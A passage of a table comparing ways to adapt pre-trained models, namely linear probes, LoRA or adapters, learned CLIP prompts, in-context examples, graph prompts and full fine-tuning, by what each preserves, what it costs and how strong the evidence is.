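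| Linear probe | Everything the backbone could do | Can't repair or add features | Strong; it can't damage the backbone, but it had the lowest accuracy of the trained image-only methods in FewTrans |
| LoRA or adapters | Old abilities, when switched off | A learning rate to choose; can cause forgetting while switched on | Strong for the new task; about equal to full fine-tuning |
| Learned prompts for CLIP | Old abilities, when removed | Often lower accuracy on novel classes while in use | Strong for base classes; poor on novel classes in FewTrans |
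| Examples in the prompt | All the model's weights | Longer inputs and a capable model | Mixed; the result depends on the task and the model's size |
| Graph prompts | The pre-trained network's weights | A prompt to train and settings to choose | Weak; a linear probe often does better |
| Full fine-tuning, averaged over several settings | Accuracy on the new task, from a bad choice of settings | Many training runs and a sensible range of learning rates | Strong for the new task; no test of unrelated old abilities |
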